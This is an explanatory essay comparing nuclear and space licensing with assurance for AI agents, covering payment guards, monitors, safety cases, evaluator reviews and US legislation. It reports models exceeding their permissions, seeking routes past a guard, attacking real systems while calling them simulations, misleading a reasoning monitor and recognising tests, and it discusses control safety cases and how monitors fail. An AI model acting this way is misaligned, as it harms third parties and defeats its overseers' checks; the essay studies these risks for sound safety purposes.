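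The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The testers were relying on the model to stay within its task, so no technical barrier had failed.

Software enforces a Mars rover's operating limits by making it drive around a keep-out zone or stop. A limit written into an AI agent's instructions doesn't force the agent to comply, though it can still help. When Anthropic reran part of one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, but the clues didn't guarantee that it would stop.

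An agent that keeps trying to finish its task may also search for a way past its guard. In the test, when one way of registering an account failed, Mythos 5 found another. The failure rate of the pond robot's whiskers depends on switches and relays that wear out, but the robot doesn't look for the moment when one sticks. Suppose an agent's guard wrongly accepts 1 in 10,000 possible requests. Random requests would rarely expose the fault, but an agent that tried a new one every second would find it in under three hours. Locking the account after five refusals would help, and so would a proof that the guard has no such fault.

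An AI model used as a guard gives weaker assurance than a fixed cap. Anthropic tested a classifier that approves or denies each action before an agent takes it. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's, and only 7% of an internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked very much like an ordinary test. A payment cap blocks every request over the limit, provided its code is correct and the agent has no other way to get the money.

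### Mistakes that look like good work

JPL's engineers could check Claude's routes because the rover stayed still until they had finished. A person can check the invoice agent's payments in the same way if the guard holds each one until the person approves it. Under a cap of £500 a day, the agent might pay ten invoices, which would take 20 minutes to check at two minutes each. If the company raised the cap to £50,000 and the agent paid 1,000 invoices, the checks would take more than 33 hours a day.

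Reviewers need more than time to catch an agent's mistakes. A payment of £5,000 for a £50 order is easy to spot, but a forged invoice might match a real one except for the account number. The reviewer would catch that only by comparing the number with a trusted record. A reviewer who read only the agent's summary would probably approve the payment.

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. Adelard questions how far this text demonstrates the reasons for a model's decisions, and whether it only makes them easier to trace. When Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on the first three incidents in July, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. It later had to change its reading of such text.

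By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that explanation, despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written.

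The same text misled an AI monitor that reviewed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the incidents, and the monitor had accepted a wrong explanation. Like the collision-avoidance software on NASA's DART spacecraft, it depended on the same faulty information as the system it was checking.

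Hiding the reasoning from the monitor isn't a general solution, though. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, since the actions alone did not raise an alarm. A company with an invoice agent would do better to give its reviewers a source that the agent cannot write to, such as the original purchase orders.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their effects and limits. It would therefore be hard to give a reliability figure for them in a safety argument. Supervision may also get harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that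 some are weakening faster than expected.

### Copies that fail together

Companies can easily run many copies of one agent, all using the same model. Suppose 40 offices each use a copy of the invoice agent, and a new style of forgery has a 1% chance of fooling any one of them. If the copies' mistakes were independent, the chance of the forgery fooling five or more offices would be about 1 in 20,000. If the copies always gave the same answer, the chance of it fooling all 40 would be 1 in 100. With a separate £500 cap for each office, the company could then lose £20,000 in a day. A single £500 cap on the shared bank account would limit the loss to £500.

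Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes, because a model's tendencies carry over from run to run but its behaviour still varies. In the Opus 4.7 incident, four separate runs of the same test all attacked the same real company. The runs shared a faulty environment as well as a model, so the model was not the only common cause. However, the internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that its target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode from earlier points.

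Using a second copy as a checker therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong and a checker misses 5% of the errors it sees. If their mistakes are independent, 10 bad payments get through for every 10,000 invoices. If the checker misses half of the agent's errors because it makes the same mistakes, and 5% of the rest, the number rises to 105. Under the space station's rule on independent controls, the two copies would count as one control if a single forgery could fool both.

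A model from a different developer might share fewer weaknesses, but the company would have to measure how often both models make mistakes on the same invoices. A fixed rule that compares account numbers with a list is a more clearly independent check.

### Freezing more than the model

A weld-inspection model takes in a film and returns a verdict, so freezing the model holds constant most of what determines the verdict. An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, tools, saved notes and whatever it reads while working. If an agent saves a false note that a supplier has a new bank account, it may later pay the wrong account even though nobody has changed the model.

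The company could freeze the instructions and tools too, and erase the notes after each task. But the invoices would still vary, and one might contain text that someone wrote to redirect the agent. The company also depends on the developer to keep the old model available.

Replacing one version of a model with another requires new evidence, and small differences are hard to detect. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training intended to teach it appropriate boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse in alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the training a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

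More tests might have made the difference clearer. Suppose one version misbehaves seriously in 2% of tests and another in 3%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would take about 3,800 tests of each version. Even then, testers would know only about the situations they had thought to include. Anthropic, for example, had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

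### Tests that the agent recognises

The formula for failure-free trials assumes that a machine behaves the same way in a test as in use. A relay can't detect that it is being tested, but Anthropic warns that AI models may recognise an evaluation and behave better during it.

Let q be the share of tests that an agent recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. Let f be its failure rate in real use, and suppose the remaining tests are just like real use. The agent then passes a test with probability

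1 − (1 − q)f.

If f is 1% and the agent recognises 90% of the tests, it passes 99.9% of them. Replacing r with this expression in the earlier formula gives the number of tests needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the real failure rate is below 1%.

| Share of tests recognised | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| None | 299 |
| Half | 598 |
| 90% | 2,995 |
| All | No number is enough |

Testers who assume the first row when the third is true will run 299 tests and conclude that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, when their results show only that it fails less than about 10% of the time. Nobody knows q for a given agent and set of tests, so testers can't choose the right row with confidence.

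Believing it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 and the internal research model wrote that they were in a simulation while attacking real systems. When Anthropic later recreated one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying these results to the real world, where the newer models' rate could be far lower than 30%. Finding out would require a more convincing simulation.

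Real work offers better evidence. Like an automatic flight termination unit, the invoice agent could run in shadow mode, processing real invoices while a person made the payments. Because its inputs would be real, the agent would be less likely to recognise that it was being tested. At ten invoices a day, it would take 30 working days to collect 299 correct decisions.

Those decisions would give evidence about ordinary mistakes but not rare ones. If one invoice in 5,000 is a skilful forgery, the trial would probably include none. Testers would have to add forgeries, and the agent might recognise them as tests.

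### Proving the guard

Formal proof avoids this problem where it applies, because it doesn't depend on a sample of tests. A model checker can confirm that a rule-based controller, such as the pond robot's, never chooses an action that its own records mark as unsafe. A language model has no readable list of rules to check, and its statements about its surroundings may be unreliable, as those of Mythos 5 were. Farrell and colleagues describe the choice as a compromise, because rule-based systems are often easier to verify but learned ones usually scale better.

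The invoice guard is a good candidate for proof because it has an exact requirement, that the payments in any 24 hours never total more than £500. A proof would also cover the unusual requests that a persistent agent might find.

The main obstacle to formal verification has been the years of expert work it took, but it now takes less. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem, proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

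The proofs cover many libraries, but they are narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 points where test programs feed data into the libraries. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a model of one type of computer. A guard with this property could still add up the payments wrongly, so the company would need a second proof that the guard enforces the £500 limit.

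Someone also has to state that limit correctly. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying what to prove and choosing the assumptions. For example, a proof that the daily total never exceeds 500 is of little use if the guard adds pounds to another currency without converting. A conventional program can check every step of an AI's proof, so the company doesn't have to trust the AI's logic. But people still have to read the proved statement and decide whether it is the one they need.

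Tolmach and Klaus also describe a use of the same methods that takes less work. The head of Anthropic's coding product used a couple of short prompts to have Claude express the code of an agent-building toolkit in formal languages. This produced 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs, including timing errors like the one that would let two £300 payments through together, but it did not show that the remaining code was correct.

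Everything the guard runs on needs its own evidence. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of a file-compression program that had been proved correct in Lean, a language for writing checked proofs. Unusual inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the software the program needs to run. A proof of a guard's code also wouldn't reveal that someone had connected the guard to the wrong network. Even a guard with a perfect proof would therefore still need ONR's second leg, an independent check of the finished system.

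### Raising the limits in stages

Europe's Jules Verne cargo ship practised its escape manoeuvre far from the space station before it approached the crew. An AI agent can likewise start harmlessly in shadow mode, then work under a small cap, and later a larger one.

AISI returned to its riskiest work in stages after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed its test design, and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI made this decision about its own work, as JPL did with its rovers.

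A good record at one stage may be weak evidence for the next. At ten invoices a day, the company would need about 300 working days without a bad payment to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are bad. That result would apply only to the small invoices under the cap. Larger invoices come from different suppliers and give forgers more reason to work carefully. A higher cap would therefore need new evidence as well as a bigger budget for losses.

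Permission to email suppliers would be a greater change, because the agent could then leak data or persuade people, and its payment record would contain almost no evidence about either. Staged use also makes sense only if early failures are tolerable. A company can absorb a £500 loss, but it can't take back a customer list the agent has emailed to a stranger. Limits on data therefore have to work from the first day.

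### What narrow permissions restore

A company can avoid many of these problems by limiting what its agent can do. Suppose the invoice agent can take only three actions: read an invoice, request a payment to a supplier already on file, and send an invoice to a person without adding a comment. It cannot run code, browse the internet or write email, and separate software enforces these limits.

| Possible harm | £500 cap alone | Cap and narrow permissions |
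|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | Up to £500 a day, to anyone | Up to £500 a day, to known suppliers |
| Leaked data | No limit | Very little, if the guard writes the payment reference itself |
| Persuasion | No limit | Very little, because staff see only the original invoice |
| Attacks on other computers | Depends on the network | None, unless the boundary fails |

This agent is much more like the robots that nuclear operators have used. Engineers can list its actions and work out the worst of them. The guard can catch many plausible mistakes by comparing each invoice with a purchase order. Forty copies can share one cap. Whether the agent can recognize a test also matters less, because the safety argument no longer depends on how it behaved in tests. Those tests would still show whether it pays invoices well enough to be worth using.

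An agent with narrow permissions can still make mistakes. It could pay a known supplier for goods that never arrived, or send staff so many invoices that they stop reading them carefully. The narrow permissions also have to exist in practice, and in Anthropic's test environments they did not.

The greater drawback is that the agent becomes less useful. It can't ask a supplier about a missing order number, so a person has to, and the company will be tempted to give the agent email. Some work can't be narrowed in this way. A programming agent has to write and run code that nobody has seen before, and a research agent has to read unfamiliar websites. Developers can run such an agent on an isolated computer and inspect the result before anyone uses it. This is harder when the result is a large program with few obvious faults, or when the agent must act on live systems to be useful.

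For those agents, a safety argument would have to rely partly on how the model itself behaves. According to Anthropic, building tests that give a representative picture of that behaviour in use is an open research problem.

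## Which licensing arrangements carry over to AI developers

A safety argument that depends partly on how a model behaves needs someone to make it, someone else to judge it, and someone to take responsibility for it if it is wrong. On a British nuclear site, the operator makes the argument and takes responsibility for it, and ONR judges it. With AI, one company may train a model that thousands of others use, so nobody is quite in the operator's position. The developer knows how it trained the model but not what each customer will connect it to, and the customers can't inspect the model.

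### Approving a use or approving a model

Approving one robot for one task in one place might correspond, for AI, to approving one model with a fixed set of tools to pay one company's invoices. Only the company can describe that use, so it would have to write the safety argument. No government could review thousands of these arguments, but British nuclear operators already authorise many lower-risk changes themselves, and a company could likewise approve its own invoice agent with capped payments. Dangerous uses often have a regulator already. For example, an operator that wants an AI agent to control equipment on a nuclear site still has to satisfy ONR.

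Some harms depend little on what a model is deployed to do. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous through any customer's account, and only the developer, or an evaluator with similar access, can assess that risk. These harms call for approval of the model itself, which is closer to an airliner's type certificate than to a nuclear safety case.

A workable system would probably need both approvals, and the developer would have to tell customers what assumptions its approval rests on. If the developer tested a model only with a person confirming every payment, a customer who removes that person can no longer rely on the tests. Six British regulatory and assurance bodies, including ONR, discussed a similar problem with robots at a workshop in 2024. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports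 that participants wanted safety arguments to state their assumptions about the system and its surroundings. They also listed off-the-shelf components, and robots used for tasks beyond their original safety limits, among the main difficulties. A general-purpose AI model is an off-the-shelf component that nearly every customer uses for a new task.

Developers also use their own models, often before anyone else can. When a developer lets a new model write code on its internal network, the same company trains the model, chooses the task and controls the network. The nuclear arrangement fits this case with the fewest changes.

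### Who holds the duty

A nuclear operator can't pass its legal responsibility to suppliers, so it has a strong reason to refuse a component it can't justify. A small company renting an AI model has less choice. It can cap payments, but it can't make the developer disclose the training data.

Customers and developers could each answer for what they control. Putting all the responsibility on customers would give developers less reason to fix faults that only they can find, while putting it all on developers would give customers less reason to limit what their agents can do. Under a split, a customer would answer if its agent paid a forged invoice within the customer's own payment cap, and the developer would answer if its model helped to build a weapon. Responsibility is harder to assign if the agent breaks into a supplier's computer to find a missing order number, because the developer trained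 a model that would do this and the customer gave it an open network connection. The law would need to settle in advance who answers to the supplier, or each could blame the other.

One of the American bills, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that another proposed framework would rely on liability for severe harms to give the developer's other obligations consequences. But the framework states this liability only as a principle, which someone would still have to turn into a workable standard.

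Liability is also weaker than a nuclear operator's duty, because it takes effect only after someone has been hurt. An operator that runs a plant without an adequate safety case breaches its licence even if nothing goes wrong.

None of these arrangements works well once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then run or alter the model, and the developer can't withdraw it. Whoever runs the model would have to bear most of the responsibility, since nobody else controls it.

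### When a change needs a new approval

Under their licences, British nuclear operators sort proposed modifications by how much harm a mistake could do, and the most serious ones get the most scrutiny. Both the developer and the customer can change an AI agent, for example when the developer replaces the model or the customer adds a tool. The customer can reassess its own changes, but for a new model it needs the developer to give notice, describe what is different, and keep the old version available while the customer repeats its tests.

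The most important change to a model may be hard to notice, and a rule that requires fresh approval at a threshold is of little use if people find out months later that the model has passed it. METR, the independent evaluator, examined whether Anthropic's models could speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed.

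Anthropic also sets this threshold itself, and updated it in the August report that METR was reviewing. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A nuclear operator writes many of its own limits too, but ONR can challenge them.

The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. This resembles starting up a new reactor, when operators raise the power in steps and check the results before going further. These limits would be harder to enforce, because engineers can measure a reactor's power directly but there is no agreed measure of a model's capability.

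### Safety cases for advanced AI

Several groups have worked out what a developer's safety case might contain. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers define the whole system and the outcomes they must prevent, then assess each part, and finally consider how the parts could fail together. It identifies four kinds of argument, which the table compares with the cases from nuclear sites and space, and with the numbered claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

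| Argument | Nuclear or space counterpart | Anthropic's claim in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inability: the model can't cause a catastrophe | 3 grams of Fukushima debris can't start a chain reaction | Strong covert capabilities are unlikely |
| Control: safeguards would stop it | A wall stronger than the glovebox arm | Safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment and "somewhat likely" to prevent it from another |
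| Trustworthiness: it would behave well even if it could do harm | Little, since most approvals avoided relying on this | Severe misalignment that is present everywhere but undetected is very unlikely |
| Deference: a trusted AI vouches for it | None | No main claim, though Claude reviewed the assessment |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models improve, because an inability argument fails once a model becomes capable enough. Developers would then rely less on the arguments that nuclear regulators find easiest to accept.

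In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argue that developers could use safety cases in their own decisions and that governments could require them. They acknowledge that more work is needed before developers or governments can rely on them heavily.

Researchers at AISI and their collaborators have since drafted examples. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out data. A red team, which plays the attacker, builds versions of the model that try to do this. The case then depends on the red team drawing out the model's full ability, the safeguards working at least as well in real use as in the tests, and the developer extrapolating cautiously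 from the results. The glovebox raised the same issue as the second condition, because a factory test gave little evidence of how the system would perform at the nuclear site.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) attempted a trustworthiness argument based on training AI systems to debate each other honestly. The argument depends on solving research problems that were still open, so it is more a research plan than a case for approval.

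Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York (2025) set out a broader structure in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. It covers both the model and the system around it, and developers who follow it consider social and ethical effects as well as technical ones. The structure suits an arrangement in which the developer and the deployer each supply part of the argument.

### What METR accepted and refused in Anthropic's case

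Of the documents AI developers have used in practice, Anthropic's risk report is the closest to a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend, makes eight main claims and gives evidence for each. It also lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

On 20 October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. In the terms of Clymer and colleagues, METR accepted the inability argument and gave little weight to control or trustworthiness.

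METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reason for agreeing matters, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model could do catastrophic harm without anyone noticing in time, a 5% chance that it has a severe hidden misalignment, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would fail. If these are independent, the combined risk is 5% × 5% × 40%, or 1 in 1,000. If the next model certainly has the capability, the risk rises to 5% × 40%, or 1 in 50, even though its training and safeguards are just as good. If the evidence can only show that the chance of hidden misalignment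 is below 20%, a cautious reviewer would have to assume a risk of 20% × 40%, or 8%.

Jurkovic and colleagues call the review "relatively lightweight" because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these reports, written as practice for possible future duties under the company's own policy. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for its assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) criticised the reasoning in a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic sent METR a revised version within three weeks. METR's *Review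 of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers a separate argument about automated research and finds that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

As in ONR's assessments, an outside expert reads the developer's argument, and the developer sometimes improves it. But ONR can withhold permission when a safety case is inadequate. METR's October finding did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, and it came about three months after the period it covered.

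The argument may also be too vague to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage, with no settled methods and few standardised claims for an auditor to verify. Anthropic's numbered claims partly address this. But it is hard to say what observation would refute "somewhat likely to be mitigated", whereas a reviewer can test whether a relay fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

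### Inspectors with access and the power to stop work

ONR's inspectors can examine a site, withhold permission for a stage of work and take enforcement action when a dutyholder does not meet its obligations. Workers can also report concerns to ONR in confidence, including concerns about AI.

Anthropic has offered the first part of this voluntarily. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessors have, along with company hardware and a place to work, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

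A developer can still remove confidential facts. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, and inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also see secrets that they can't publish. But ONR can act on what it sees, whereas METR can only publish and persuade, so every redaction reduces METR's influence.

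Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time, and that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that these ties haven't stopped it from speaking out, but they don't answer the objection that Anthropic could revoke its authority.

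Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a wider accord with the White House on 29 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026) and has no penalties for missing a deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

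If a government inspector had the power to stop work, the developer would be the obvious place to use it, because it can quickly cut off every customer by switching off the model on its own servers. But this could interrupt thousands of businesses that had done nothing wrong, so an inspector may hesitate. Smaller orders would help, such as withdrawing one tool or halting only the developer's internal use. Customers that depend on a model would also need a plan for losing it, much as an electricity grid has to cope when a reactor shuts down.

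### American laws and bills compared by power

Three American states have passed laws that mostly require publication and reporting from developers of the most advanced models (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The Illinois law includes audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though OpenAI had once called for licensing. Three federal proposals would go further, but none was law on 4 December 2026 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

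| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who checks | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The developer, which publishes a framework and reports incidents within 15 days | No approval needed |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The developer, which reports incidents within 72 hours | No approval needed |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | The developer, and an independent auditor each year from 2028 | No approval needed |
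| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill | Independent verification organisations | Government could block a dangerous model, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senate bill | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |

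The SAFE AI Act is the closest to ONR's arrangement, because its inspectors would work for the government and would test models before internal use as well as before release. MONITOR has the clearest licence, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. FRONTIER leaves the most to the verifiers.

The state laws also define catastrophe in a way that fits a nuclear accident better than harm from a widely used model. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that these laws count a risk as catastrophic only if the harm would come from a single incident, a condition that an earlier federal draft left out. If one flaw made thousands of copies of an agent each do moderate damage, lawyers could argue over whether that was one incident or thousands.

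The federal proposals have changed quickly. The original FRONTIER Act, dated 23 July, was meant to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and had a full draft about two weeks later.

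The SAFE AI Act may not become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. Even if the Act passed, most of it would not apply for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

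The burden of proof also differs. A nuclear operator must show that its plant is safe, and if the evidence is unclear, it doesn't get permission. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would have put the burden on the government instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, called this an enormously high bar. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Amodei's reply, in which he conceded that the company could have handled the draft better.

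METR's October review found that the risk was probably low but that the evidence was far from adequate. On those findings, a regulator applying the nuclear rule could have refused permission or attached conditions until the evidence improved, while the government would have had no grounds to bring a case under Anthropic's draft.

### Do safety cases encourage people to fool themselves?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people who are asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and she would rather they look for ways it could be dangerous. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the Nimrod crash supports her. He found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, and that this assumption undermined the work on its safety case. An independent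 adviser had also endorsed that work without properly examining it.

Anthropic's report contains an argument of the same type. It cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. That experience is evidence, but a new model may differ from the earlier ones in a way that affects this risk.

Clymer and colleagues suggest that a second team write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the regulator read it alongside the developer's safety case. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases renamed risk cases, to change what their writers look for. METR does part of this job, but a full risk case would need a team with full access, enough time and an incentive to make the strongest case it can. The six companies are hiring their own auditors by 31 December, but this may not be enough, since the Nimrod's safety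 case was flawed despite having an outside adviser.

### Paperwork, independence and expertise

Nuclear licensing is slow and expensive, and some of the spending does little to improve safety. Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) made 47 recommendations for simplifying it, including a single commission to lead where regulators overlap. AI developers in the United States could face a similar overlap between state and federal rules. They also have trade secrets to protect. NetChoice, an industry group, objected to an earlier federal draft on those grounds, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

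This is a strong argument against requiring a full safety case from every company that uses an agent. It is weaker against licensing the developers of the most capable models, because the United States has only about five such developers. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, makes another argument in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. He expects fixed rules to fall behind the technology and prefers a competitive market of verifiers. ONR's goal-setting rules already avoid much of that problem, and a competitive market may let developers choose the least strict verifier.

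Space agencies let the organisation that understands the machine approve it. This has worked well for JPL's rovers, but when JPL is wrong, it loses only its own rover. An AI developer's mistake can harm people who never agreed to the risk, as a stray rocket can, and private rocket launches need a government licence. For low-risk decisions, a developer could, without waiting for a law, copy NASA's practice of having safety engineers report outside the project.

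Governments may lack the staff to do better. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a check before release is only as strong as the staff and tools of the agency behind it, in this case the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. It thinks that because there are so few developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a new private industry. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, favours independent monitors inside the companies, which would at least place inspectors alongside the people with the expertise.

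ONR dealt with its own shortage by forming a team of safety and security inspectors who specialise in AI, and by making operators explain their systems. An inspector can notice a gap in an argument without being able to build a reactor. This approach works when the operator understands the machine. If Cotra is right about the science, even AI developers can't yet fully explain their models, and better inspectors would not solve that problem. An inspector could still reject the explanation and insist on limits that don't depend on it.
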